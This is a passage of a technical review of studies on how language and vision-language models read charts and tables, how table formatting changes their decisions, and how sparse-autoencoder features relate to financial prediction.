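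The gap could arise because the charts lacked information needed to judge the claims. To check, Ho and colleagues had one master's student judge 50 of the claims from tables and another judge them from charts. The students scored 94.0 and 96.0 respectively, a difference of about one claim. This is weak evidence that people find charts as easy as tables, because with only one student per format, a difference in skill could hide a difference in difficulty. It is better evidence that the charts held the necessary information, because the student who saw only the charts judged nearly all of the sampled claims correctly.

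### Adding a chart to the table

A chart adds no information to a table of the same numbers, so a model that receives both should score about as well as it does with the table alone. All 12 models did better with both than with the chart alone, but adding the chart to the table helped some models and hurt others. On the 162 claims, InternVL3-38B improved from 82.4 to 88.8, while Llama-3.2-11B-Vision fell from 68.8 to 59.8. On the second set, six models, mostly the larger ones, improved and six got worse.

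Ho and colleagues give one score for each setting and don't report how often answers change when the same input is sent again, so some of the smaller changes may be random variation. InternVL3-38B's gain, for example, amounts to about ten claims. The weakest models' losses are too large to explain this way. LLaVA-v1.6-34B lost almost 20 points when it received a chart that it could have ignored. A manager who adds a chart to her spreadsheet cells could therefore get a worse answer, at least from a model of this kind.

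### Pictures or charts?

The tables in this experiment were text and the charts were images, so the gap could come from the image encoder rather than from charts themselves. Results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B suggest otherwise. In van Sprang and colleagues' tests, this model answered exam questions as well from pictures of text as from the text itself, yet here it dropped from 86.2 with tables to 67.6 with charts. But those tests used exam questions and this experiment used claims about data, and a proper comparison would also need to test the model on a picture of the table.

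*TABVERSE* (2026) gives the same vision-language model each table as text in three markup languages (HTML, Markdown and LaTeX) and as an image rendered from each version. It has no charts, so it can only separate the effect of showing a table as an image from the effect of the markup language.

*Which Source Wins?* (2026) replaced charts with pictures of tables to study how models choose between conflicting sources. It used 229 questions for which a chart and a written report gave different answers, and measured how far six models shifted from one source to the other as the researchers degraded each. When a picture of the underlying table replaced the chart, four models showed no clear change and the other two changed in opposite directions. This fits the idea that models treat both kinds of picture alike when choosing between sources, but it does not show that they read both equally well.

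### Evidence in the hidden states

A model could fail with a chart because it never extracts the relevant information, or because it extracts it but doesn't use it. In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. They ran three of the open models on the same 162 claims and, at every layer, trained probes, which are classifiers that here predicted from the hidden states whether a claim was true. One probe used only the state at the last position of the input, where the model begins its response. The other used the average of the states at all positions.

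They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 50 percent. As a control, they trained probes on runs in which the model received the claim without evidence, because a claim's wording can be a clue to whether it is true.

| Input and probe | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B |
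|---|---|---|---|
| Table, last position | 72.7 | 83.4 | 72.2 |
| Bar chart, last position | 61.9 | 72.2 | 63.3 |
| Bar chart, average of all positions | 88.3 | 88.9 | 86.8 |
| Claim without evidence | 58.5 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

(AUROC in percent, at the best layer.)

At the last position, the chart probes scored about 10 points below the table probes and less than 5 points above the control, so the chart had added little there. Probes on the averaged states scored much higher for charts, but for tables they scored lower than those at the last position, at 65 to 70 percent. InternVL3-8B itself judged 56.2 percent of the claims correctly from bar charts, while the probe on its averaged states got 82.7 percent right. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the evidence in a chart but fail to carry it to the position where it is needed.

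The low scores at the last position are easier to interpret than the high scores from the averages. The averages include the states at the chart's positions. Because the chart comes before the claim in the prompt, these states are the same whatever the claim is, so they contain no information about whether it is true. Yet the averaged states gave high scores at every layer, even the early ones, where the model has had little opportunity to compare the claim with the chart.

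The probes might have used a shortcut. The 162 claims concern only 70 tables, and Kumar and colleagues held out one claim at a time, so a probe had often trained on other claims about the same chart. If claims about one chart tend to have related labels, a probe could do well by recognising the chart. The control with the claim alone can't detect this, because it removes the chart. Holding out all the claims about a chart together would reveal it. However, the same shortcut should also have helped the probes on averaged table states, and those probes did poorly, so the shortcut may not explain the results.

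The prompt used to measure the models' accuracy also complicates the interpretation of the last position, because it told them to think step by step before answering. At the end of such a prompt, a model is about to write the first word of its reasoning and may not reach a verdict until much later. Evidence that is missing at that point could still be present when the model decides.

The size of the gap also varied between experiments. With coloured bar charts, Ho and colleagues had found 80.0 for tables and 61.1 for charts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Kumar and colleagues used a slightly different prompt with the same model and found 70.5 for tables and 65.9 for charts. For the other two models, the results changed by only a few points.

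### Attention to the chart

Kumar and colleagues next looked at how much attention the last position pays to the image. They divided the share of attention that goes to image positions by the share of all positions that belong to the image:

relative attention = (attention to the image / all attention) / (image positions / all positions)

If an image takes up 80 percent of the input and receives 8 percent of the attention, the ratio of its attention share to its input share is 0.1. In the final layer, this ratio was 0.04 to 0.11 for the two Qwen models and 0.93 for InternVL3-8B. Kumar and colleagues infer that the models fail in different ways, with the Qwen models largely bypassing the chart and InternVL attending to it without integrating the information.

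Asking the models to describe the chart before judging the claim lowered macro-F1 on bar charts by 13.5 points for the smaller Qwen model and 3.3 for the larger one, but raised it by 4.6 for InternVL. In a handful of the smaller Qwen model's errors, it had usually invented values or names. This is consistent with the model attending too little to the image, but misreading the image could cause the same errors.

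None of this evidence shows what causes the wrong answers, and Kumar and colleagues call it diagnostic rather than causal. As in Cho and Park's experiments, a successful probe may be detecting information that the model does not use in its decision. High similarity between whole hidden states also does not rule out different representations. In the three-number example, charts of rising and falling revenue had a similarity of 0.90 despite their opposite meanings. Kumar and colleagues therefore cannot rule them out by citing the high similarity between tables and charts in the deeper layers.

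### Following one bar through a model

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) used patching, which gives causal evidence, to trace how two models read a single bar. The study generated 500 simple vertical bar charts with made-up names, an axis starting at zero and whole-number answers. The questions had the form "read the exact value of this series at this label". Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B answered about 97 percent of the 5,932 questions correctly. The same Qwen model scored only 66.0 percent in Kumar and colleagues' test with bar charts. Kumar and colleagues' charts were more varied and the claims could involve several comparisons, so the models' difficulty there can't simply be an inability to read a bar.

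Niu and colleagues compared pairs of charts that differed in one respect. In one pair, the bar in question might reach 15 in the original chart and 20 in the changed one. They ran the model on the changed chart but copied in some hidden states from its run on the original. To measure the effect, let M be the log-probability of answering 15 minus the log-probability of answering 20. With M_o for the original chart, M_c for the changed chart and M_p for the patched run, restoration is

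R = (M_p − M_c) / (M_o − M_c)

If M is 8 for the original, −8 for the changed chart and 4 after patching, R is 12/16, or 0.75. An R of 1 means the copied states fully restored the original preference, and 0 means they had no effect.

When the researchers copied the states around the top of the bar as the image entered the language model, R averaged 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL. Copying the part of the bar that was the same in both charts gave only 0.33 and 0.49, although that part covered more than twice as many positions. So the models' answers depend mainly on where the bar ends. The shared part probably has some effect because the image encoder has already mixed information between neighbouring patches.

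A chart with several series also needs a legend to link each name to a colour. Niu and colleagues swapped two names in the legend, then copied in the original legend states at an early layer. This restored most of the original preference (R = 0.97 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL). When they also reset the states at the series name in the question to their swapped-legend values at a deeper layer, R fell to 0.54 and 0.70. Resetting the states at the category name or the bar instead made little or no difference. The legend therefore affects the answer partly through the series name in the question.

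If information from the image has already moved to the question tokens by the middle layers, the last position can obtain it there and attend less to the image. Low attention to the image in Qwen's final layer is therefore compatible with the model using the chart.

In their last experiment, Niu and colleagues tested whether a model combines the height of a bar with the scale of the axis. Each test used four charts:

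| | Original axis | Axis with doubled values |
|---|---|---|
| Original bar | 10 | 20 |
| Bar one tick taller | 15 | 30 |

(An example with ticks of 5.)

They ran each model on the chart that shows 10, copied in the bar's states from the chart that shows 15, and copied in the axis states from the chart that shows 20. Combining the copied height and scale correctly gives 30, which neither source shows. InternVL preferred the correct value to the other three in 99.6 percent of cases, and Qwen did in 90.8 percent. Qwen also reached 99.6 percent when both sets of states came from the chart that shows 30, so its states for height and scale depend somewhat on the rest of the picture. But both models represent height and scale in a form that later layers can combine. The answer changes in step with each part of the chart, which is evidence of equivariance.

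The unpatched answers also test invariance directly. When Niu and colleagues changed something irrelevant to the question, the answer stayed correct or stayed incorrect in more than 99 percent of pairs. Axis changes were the hardest for the models. Qwen read both the original and the rescaled chart correctly in only 72.0 percent of pairs, and InternVL in 85.0 percent.

The patching experiments leave out all of these failures. Niu and colleagues kept only cases in which both models answered every unpatched chart correctly, which left 4,903 of 10,000 sets in the four-chart test. The experiments explain how exact reading succeeds on clean synthetic charts with vertical bars, but not why a model misjudges a real chart.

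### Where scatter plots go wrong

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) studied failures on scatter plots in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. Each plot had 1 to 16 points, and each point had its own combination of shape and colour. Three open models had to give the number of points, a point's coordinates, the distance between two points, the highest or lowest point, or the average position. They answered between 55 and 69 percent of the questions correctly. All three could count a single point, but none ever counted 16 correctly.

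Probes could read the position of every point from the image encoder with perfect accuracy, even when the model gave the wrong answer. They were less accurate in the language model's layers. Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision when the image entered the language model and never recovered, but it stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best at listing coordinates. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the handoff from the image encoder to the language model. However, the probes could detect only information that a weighted sum can extract, so the positions might still have been present in a more complicated form.

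The researchers gave the models the correct coordinates as text, and the results support their conclusion. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did substantially better, so inaccurate reading had caused many of their errors. Their scores remained below 100 percent, so some errors arose after the reading step.

Tartaglini and colleagues also tested plots of 16 to 128 points with questions about the overall pattern, such as whether two quantities were strongly correlated or which point was an outlier. The correct coordinates made the answers to these questions worse, so a table is not always the better format. If a manager wants to know whether sales rise with advertising across 100 shops, some models may answer better from a chart than from 100 pairs of numbers.

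Training on 100,000 examples raised the models' accuracy from 54–67 percent to 78–86 percent. Tartaglini and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' architecture. The result doesn't establish this, since more data or a different training method might reduce the errors further.

### Lengths, colours and legends

A chart can represent a number by the length of a bar, the position of a dot, the area of a circle or the darkness of a colour. Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *EncQA*, tested whether the choice matters, using 2,076 synthetic charts and nine models. The table shows three of their tasks for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024:

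| How the chart shows the number | Read a value | Find the largest or smallest | Say which of two charts has the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 99 | 98 |
| Position | 54 | 93 | 70 |
| Area | 20 | 96 | 100 |
| Darkness of colour | 16 | 100 | 100 |

(Percent correct.)

GPT-4o nearly always found the longest or shortest bar, but it read a bar's value to within the allowed 5 percent only 38 percent of the time. A program that answered 50 every time would do about as well, because the values came from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Given the invented company's chart, such a model could probably tell that the third quarter was the lowest but not that revenue had fallen by 18 percent.

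Area and colour were harder to read than length and position because they require a legend rather than just an axis. Reasoning at length before answering helped with some tasks that involve counting and then comparing, but not with most combinations of task and encoding. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 read bars correctly 34 percent of the time.

These results seem to conflict with GPT-4o's reported 85.7 percent on ChartQA, a widely used test of questions about charts from the web. To find out why ChartQA is easier, one of the researchers went through its 1,250 human-written test questions. Text in the image was enough to answer 81 percent of them, for instance because the value was printed next to the bar. A chart with printed values is partly a picture of a table, so a high score on such charts is weak evidence that a model can read the bars. Companies can easily make their charts more dependable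 inputs by printing the values.

### Newer models

The models in these five studies of charts date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show the limit of current models. Models are also improving quickly at related work. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 configurations of models available in September 2026 on professional workbook tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still passed only 38.3 percent of attempts. No other model passed more than about 30 percent. *GDP.xlsx* tests workbooks rather than charts, and a model can fail its tasks for many reasons, so it doesn't measure the gap between tables and charts in today's best models.

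### Which stage fails

The studies of hidden states agree that, for the models they tested, the image encoder is probably not the main problem with simple charts. Tartaglini and colleagues could read the positions of points from the encoder perfectly, and Niu and colleagues showed that later layers can use the information it supplies about a bar's height. Mukherjee and colleagues did not look inside their models, but GPT-4o could find the longest bar without being able to say how long it was, which also suggests that the trouble often starts after the model has detected the shapes.

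The studies disagree about where the loss starts. Tartaglini and colleagues place it at the entrance to the language model, while Kumar and colleagues place it inside the model, between the chart and the end of the prompt. Both could be right, because the first study probed for the coordinates of a point and the second for the truth of a claim. The evidence for the earlier loss is stronger, because supplying the coordinates as text fixed many of the errors. The evidence for the later loss comes only from probes and attention measurements.

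Patching could test the later explanation. A researcher would take a claim that a model judges correctly from the table but wrongly from the chart. The claim is worded the same in both prompts, so she could copy its hidden states from the table run into the chart run. If the verdict became correct, the model could use the evidence once it was in the claim's hidden states, and the failure with the chart came earlier. If the verdict stayed wrong, those states were not enough to correct it, and she could try patching states at later positions.

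## The same spreadsheet rows written in different formats

A model given figures as text doesn't have to read bar heights, but the manager still has to choose how to write the figures down. Converting a spreadsheet's grid into the single sequence of a prompt means deciding which cells come first, what separates them and how often to repeat the column names. Researchers call this conversion serialization.

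### One row in five formats

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, use the example of a blood donor who last gave blood 21 months ago. She has donated three times, 750 cubic centimetres in all, and her first donation was 70 months ago. In five formats, her row looks like this:

```
Array:      Recency, Frequency, Monetary, Time
            [21.0, 3.0, 750.0, 70.0]

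List:       - Recency: 21.0
            - Frequency: 3.0
            - Monetary: 750.0
            - Time: 70.0

Sentences:  The Recency is 21.0. The Frequency is 3.0.
            The Monetary is 750.0. The Time is 70.0.

JSON:       {"Recency": 21.0, "Frequency": 3.0,
             "Monetary": 750.0, "Time": 70.0}

Markdown:   | Recency | Frequency | Monetary | Time |
            |---------|-----------|----------|------|
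            | 21.0    | 3.0       | 750.0    | 70.0 |
```

The names and values are the same in every format, but the tokens around them differ. In the list, the sentences and the JSON, "Monetary" comes directly before 750.0. In the array and the Markdown table, a model has to match the third value with the third name. The amount of preceding text also differs, with two numbers before 750.0 inside the array's brackets and eleven words before it in the sentences. A hidden state depends on all the text before it, so the state at 750.0 will differ between formats, at least in the early layers.

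Models also split numbers into tokens differently. Borisova, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs*, noticed that Mistral-Nemo splits every number into single digits, while Llama 3 often uses three-digit tokens. The number 750 can therefore take up three tokens in Mistral-Nemo and one in Llama 3.

Some conversions lose information. A spreadsheet may have one merged cell, "Revenue", above the columns for three quarters. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, point out that CSV and ordinary Markdown can't mark merged cells. HTML and LaTeX can, but they need more tokens. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications, Markdown versions used 42 percent fewer tokens than HTML ones. If a conversion drops the merged heading, a changed answer isn't a failure of invariance, because the input no longer contains the same information.

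### Keeping labels next to values

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, measured how much position matters by testing three small models on 256-cell tables in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. Given a value in one column, the models had to find the value in another column of the same row. They received every table twice, once written row by row with the column names at the top, and once column by column with each name beside its values.

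The better format depended on the table's shape. Accuracy was 42 to 54 points higher with row-by-row writing on the tallest tables, and 35 to 59 points higher with column-by-column writing on the widest. The errors followed the same pattern. When one of the models received the widest tables row by row, its answer came from the correct row 69 percent of the time but from the correct column only 4 percent of the time.

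In a separate run over 16 shapes, the two formats differed by about 2 points on average, but by up to 50 points for some shapes. The run also included tables written column by column. Accuracy on these was 6 percent when all the names were at the top and 36 percent when each name was beside its column.

These formats differ in their tokens as well as their order. To isolate order, Ma and colleagues gave one model lists of labelled records, such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=apple", and asked which value two groups had in common. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33 percent when each group's records were listed together and 11 percent when the groups were fully interleaved. Only the records' positions could have caused the drop, because the records and tokens were identical. The models were small and the data synthetic, and the experiments don't show what happens inside the model.

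JSON repeats the column labels in every row, which keeps each label next to its value. According to *TABQAWORLD* (2026), this helps models look up single values, but the extra text makes calculations across several rows harder. The best format also depends on the model. In *TeleTables*, most models did best with HTML, but the Llama models did best with Markdown. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tests agents that search a collection of documents, found HTML better than a form of Markdown for 7 of 11 agents, mostly by modest margins.

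Training may explain some of these preferences. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that did worse when given tables in a format it had not been trained on. Training it on that format recovered most of the loss.

### Models that choose from a fixed list

These comparisons report average accuracy, but a company that uses a model to sort customers also needs to know whether the format changes an individual customer's result. Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven models, four of them typed decision models.

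A typed decision model is a language model that answers with a probability for each of a fixed set of options, such as 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in 2026, and trained it so that its probabilities would match how often its answers are right. The test also included three other typed decision models (Clef, Kev-27B and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions) and three ordinary language models (GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B). Clef and Kev-27B started from Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing these three models holds the underlying model constant.

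The models had three tasks:

- **Row classification:** assign a class to each of 3,481 rows from ten datasets, such as whether a donor will give again.
- **Fact verification:** decide whether a table supports or refutes each of 2,000 claims.
- **Anomaly detection:** decide whether each of 5,059 records is normal.

The researchers sent each request in its original form and in rewritten forms, using whichever of 21 types of rewrite suited the task. Some rewrites changed the question, for example by renaming the options. Others changed the table's format or the order of its rows or columns. To check that nothing was lost, they recovered the original request from each rewrite. Row order was the exception, because changing it can change whether a claim about the "first" row is true, so they left such claims out of the analysis of table rewrites.

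### How many decisions flip

A decision counts as flipped when it differs from the model's decision on the original request. Models can change their answers even when the request is not rewritten, so Zhang and colleagues sent the identical request again and measured how often the decision flipped (the re-send rate). REST's comparison of text with images lacked this baseline.

| Model | Identical request | Each of four other row formats | At least one of six table rewrites | Most that re-sending could explain |
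|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7 | 12.8–15.0 | 33.8 | 25.3 |
| Clef | 1.6 | 11.8–14.3 | 31.7 | 9.0 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 14.0–17.0 | 32.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 17.2–18.3 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 17.4–17.7 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 12.4–18.4 | 31.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 15.6–21.3 | 35.5 | 2.4 |

(Percentage of row classifications that changed. The six rewrites are the four formats and two changes of column order.)

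Changing the rows from the original array format to a list, sentences, JSON or a Markdown table changed 12 to 21 percent of their classifications. Between 31.7 and 42.8 percent of classifications changed under at least one of the six rewrites.

The last column allows for the fact that six attempts give random variation six chances to change a decision. If a model flips a share p of its decisions at random each time, the share that flips at least once in k attempts is

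1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For GPT-6 Luna, this gives 1 − 0.867⁶, or 57.5 percent, more than the 42.8 percent observed. The formula overstates the effect because random flips tend to recur in the same uncertain rows. GPT-6 Luna's 42.8 percent does not measure sensitivity to format, because the researchers ran this model at a setting that makes its output partly random, and each new format changed only about 4 percentage points more of the decisions than resending the same request did. Random variation cannot account for the other six models' flips.

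GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same answer to an identical request, but rewriting the table changed 39.6 percent of its classifications. Testing the model only by repeating requests would have missed this inconsistency. Reversing the order of the options changed 23 percent of classifications, and across the three tasks, at least 92 percent of these changes were to the option that now came first.

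All these flips are measured against the array, the only one of the five formats that gives neither a name beside each value nor a marked cell. Flips between two other formats, such as the list and the JSON version, might be rarer. The rewrites also kept the same column names and units, so the results don't cover a spreadsheet that gives revenue as 97,000 thousand instead of 97 million.

### Why accuracy can stay the same

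Suppose a bank asks a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether to offer a customer credit, first with each customer's details as an array and then as JSON:

| | Right with JSON | Wrong with JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the array | 725 | 75 |
| Wrong with the array | 75 | 125 |

The model is right about 800 of the 1,000 customers in each format, so its accuracy is 80 percent both times. But 150 decisions flip between formats, 75 from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right. For those 150 customers, the offer depends on how someone exported the file. Comparing accuracy doesn't reveal this because the two kinds of flip cancel out.

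Such a balance would be unlikely if the flips were spread randomly across customers. With 800 right decisions and 200 wrong ones, flipping a random 15 percent would change 120 right decisions and only 30 wrong ones, and accuracy would drop to 71 percent. The losses and gains can cancel only if the flips fall mostly on decisions that are right about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues found roughly this in row classification. They call a decision fragile if at least one rewrite of the table flips it. Of all Clef's decisions, 16 percent were fragile and right, and 16 percent were fragile and wrong. Shuffling the columns changed 20.4 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's classifications but moved its macro-F1 only from 52.2 to 52.5.

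The format sometimes changed the scores. Writing the rows as JSON instead of an array raised Qwen's macro-F1 by 7.4 points, and the array was the weakest of the five formats for six of the seven models. Removing information had a clearer effect than changing the format. When the researchers removed the column names, 41 percent of Kev-27B's decisions flipped and its macro-F1 fell from 55.2 to 44.7.

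A likely reason for the near-cancellation is that a rewrite shifts the model's probabilities slightly and flips only close decisions. The margin of a decision is

m = log p(chosen option) − log p(next best option)

and the decision flips if a rewrite pushes m below zero. With two options, a probability of 0.55 gives a margin of 0.20, and a probability of 0.95 gives a margin of 2.94. A shift of 0.5 towards the other option would reduce the first probability to 0.43 and flip the decision. It would reduce the second only to 0.92. For the decision models, flip rates calculated on this assumption matched the observed ones closely.

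If this explanation is right, a model's decisions may change with the format even when a feature is nearly invariant. The invented revenue feature responded at 0.90 to the chart and 1.00 to the spreadsheet. If the model answered that revenue had fallen sharply only when a later layer received a value above 0.95, it would still give different answers for the two inputs. Zhang and colleagues did not look at hidden states, so it is unknown whether their flips come from small differences in otherwise shared features.

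### Confidence as a sign of fragility

If close decisions are the ones that flip, a model's confidence should help identify them. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of measuring confidence. For a decision model, they used the probability it returns for its chosen option. For an ordinary language model, they asked the same question ten times, with random variation allowed, and measured how often the answers matched the original decision. They also asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

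They scored each measure by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen decision that flips had lower confidence than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Measure of confidence | Score for predicting flips | Fragile among the most confident quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Returned probability | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Clef | Returned probability | 0.85 | 1.4 |
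| Kev-27B | Returned probability | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Returned probability | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Ten answers | 0.83 | 20.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stated | 0.72 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ten answers | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stated | 0.60 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ten answers | 0.64 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Stated | 0.50 | 26.8 |

(Row classification. The scores cover rewrites of the question as well as the table.)

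The probabilities returned by the decision models were good indicators of which decisions were fragile. In the quarter of rows where the models were least confident, 77 to 81 percent of decisions were fragile, compared with at most 3.1 percent in the most confident quarter. GPT-6 Luna Decisions was less dependable on fact verification, where 15.5 percent of its most confident verdicts were fragile.

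Asking the model ten times can work nearly as well, but it takes ten extra answers and can't distinguish between rows on which all ten agree. This may be why GPT-6 Luna's most confident quarter of rows was no more stable than the next quarter. Stated confidence predicted flips less well than the ten answers did for all three language models, and for Llama it was no better than guessing.

A company could use returned probabilities to decide which rows a person should review, or which to send again in other formats. Zhang and colleagues tested resending by combining the answers from all five formats. Combining answers for every row raised macro-F1 by 2.0 to 6.4 points for six of the models. For the decision models, combining them only for the least confident quarter of rows gave 79 to 89 percent of that gain. But most of the gain came from no longer relying on the array. The best single format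 did about as well as the combination, or better, so choosing a good format at the start would take fewer model calls.

Confidence is much less useful for finding errors that don't depend on format. About 23 percent of Jev's row classifications were wrong but stayed the same under every rewrite. Its average confidence in these was 0.78, compared with 0.79 for classifications that were stable and correct. A bank that reviewed only customers with low-confidence classifications would miss most of these errors.

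For some tasks, a company can avoid serialization. Conventional classifiers and models built for tables take the columns directly as data. With about 64 or more labelled rows, they matched or beat all seven language models on row classification. For looking up exact values, Ma and colleagues recommend a database query.

### Studies in which format mattered less

Three other studies found smaller effects of format, but their measures could hide many individual changes.

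Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, studied systems that search a collection for the table that answers a question. They wrote the tables in six formats, including CSV, HTML, Markdown and sentences, and describe the results as broadly stable. One system, Qwen3-E4B, ranked the correct table first for 18.6 to 25.7 percent of questions, depending on the format. Another, Stella, varied more, from 8.6 to 31.4 percent. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the test used 70 questions, so Qwen3-E4B's best and worst formats may differ by five questions.

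Tian and colleagues also found that when they switched from their mixed format to another, the same table came first for only 34 to 59 percent of questions. The search always gives the same result for the same input, so the format caused these changes. Most of these changes don't affect the success rate because they replace one wrong table with another, but someone who relied on the retrieved table would still have received different figures.

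Upadhyay, Ataey and colleagues (2025) compared JSON with dataframes, a common way of holding tables in Python, in *On the Comprehensibility of Multi-structured Financial Documents using LLMs and Pre-processing Tools*. They asked each model 53 questions about tables in Canadian companies' financial documents and gave it the correct table for each question. GPT-4 answered 100.0 percent correctly with JSON and 96.2 percent with dataframes. GPT-4o scored 96.2 percent with JSON and 92.4 percent with dataframes. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with dataframes, scoring 84.9 percent compared with 75.4 percent with JSON.

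They don't report how many answers switch between right and wrong when the format changes, but the scores limit the number. If a model makes e₁ errors in one format and e₂ in the other, between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂ answers switch. GPT-4 made no errors with JSON and two with dataframes, so exactly two answers switched. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 13 errors with JSON and 8 with dataframes, so between 5 and 21 of its 53 answers switched. Near-perfect accuracy in both formats is therefore good evidence of stability, but similar middling scores are not.

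Borisova and colleagues tested 3,017 tables as images and in four text formats, and found that average scores for the text formats differed by at most about 4 percent. Most of the tasks asked for a written description, which the researchers scored by its similarity to a reference text. A description can score well on this measure despite an important error. For example, "Revenue rose from 118 to 97 million" shares six of its seven words with the correct "Revenue fell from 118 to 97 million". Averaging over models and datasets can also hide opposite effects that cancel out, as happened with different table shapes in Ma and colleagues' results.

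Scores were about 1 to 13 percent higher on average when tables were given as images rather than text. This may reflect the choice of models, because only Gemini 2.0 Flash handled both formats. The digits were visible in the images, so the result doesn't conflict with models' lower scores on charts.

The effect of format depends on the task as well as the measure. For Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, a different table format changed 3 to 6 percent of verdicts in fact verification, compared with 12 to 17 percent of row classifications. This may be partly because the original fact-verification request already laid the data out as a table. But a table also usually settles whether a claim about it is true, whereas four numbers about a donor leave it uncertain whether she will give blood again, so more of the row classifications are close decisions that a small shift can flip. Format should therefore matter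 less when the manager asks whether revenue fell in the third quarter than when she asks which customers are likely to leave.

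## Financial concepts found inside language models

The revenue feature in the three-number example was invented. Three studies from 2025 used SAEs to look for real financial features, either to predict share prices and profits or to change a model's judgements.

The most thorough of these studies is *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025). It examined Gemma-2-9B-IT, a text-only Google model with 9 billion parameters, using an SAE that Google DeepMind had already trained on a middle layer. Most of the SAE's 131,072 features have nothing to do with finance, so the researchers first had to find the ones that do.

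### Matching features to topics

The 2025 version of the study relied on existing automatic labels for the features. A revision from 2026 started from the concepts instead. Chen and colleagues listed 46 economic topics, such as leverage, unemployment and revenue growth, and had GPT write short phrases about each in the style of a financial journalist. For every feature j, they measured the average activity Aₖⱼ on the phrases about topic k. They subtracted the feature's average over all topics, set negative results to zero, and worked out what share πₖⱼ of the remaining activity belonged to each topic. The score for matching a feature to a topic is

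sₖⱼ = Aₖⱼ × πₖⱼ

Suppose there were only three topics, and a feature averaged 6 on revenue growth, 3 on leverage and 0 on unemployment. Its overall average is 3. Subtracting that from each topic's average leaves a positive value only for revenue growth, which therefore has a share of 1 and a score of 6. The feature counts as fully specific to revenue growth, although it also responds to leverage.

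The researchers then dropped features whose remaining activity was spread too widely across the 46 topics, which left 7,278 features. The cut-off still allows a feature's activity to spread over about ten topics. To check the labels, they steered Gemma with the top three features for each topic, and the words it produced matched the label in nearly every case.

That is good evidence that the features relate to their topics, but not that any of them represents a fall in revenue, because the method compares revenue with other topics and never rising revenue with falling revenue.

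### Predicting returns

Chen and colleagues ran 2.1 million overnight Reuters alerts about US companies through Gemma and trained a simple classifier on the features to predict whether each share price would rise. Every day, their strategy bought the fifth of companies with the highest predicted probabilities and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They judged it by its Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their variability:

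Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return / standard deviation of daily returns)

The 252 is the number of trading days in a year. A strategy that earns 0.1 percent a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, has a ratio of about 5.3.

The 7,278 features gave a ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for a classifier trained on Gemma's final hidden states. When the strategy weighted companies by market value, the ratios fell to 1.99 and 1.55, which means that much of the performance came from smaller companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade. The comparison also favours the features because they come from a middle layer, while the hidden states come from the last layer, which specialises in choosing the next token. Hidden states from the same middle layer might have performed as well as the features.

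The classifier predicted the return's direction correctly 51.45 percent of the time. In the years it was predicting, about 51.4 percent of alerts preceded a non-positive return, so always predicting "not positive" would have been right about as often. The Sharpe ratio is better evidence of a real signal, since a constant prediction gives no way to choose between companies.

### Predicting earnings surprises

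An earnings surprise is a gap between a company's reported profit per share and what analysts had forecast. Zhang, Liu and Du (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, tried to predict these gaps from transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. They used 9,324 calls by large US companies from 2012 to 2014. The size of a surprise is

ES = (reported profit per share − average forecast) / standard deviation of forecasts

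The researchers labelled calls positive if the surprise that followed was 0.5 or more and negative if it was −0.5 or less, and discarded the rest. They ran each transcript through Gemma 2, added up each feature's activity over all the tokens, and kept the features that best separated the two classes. They then trained a classifier on those features to predict the surprise, which was about three months away.

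| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state, 2B model | 77.0 | 63.4 |
| All 16,000 or so features, 2B model | 77.4 | 64.2 |
| 1,500 selected features, 2B model | 79.3 | 65.7 |
| 4,500 selected features, 9B model | 80.1 | 66.8 |

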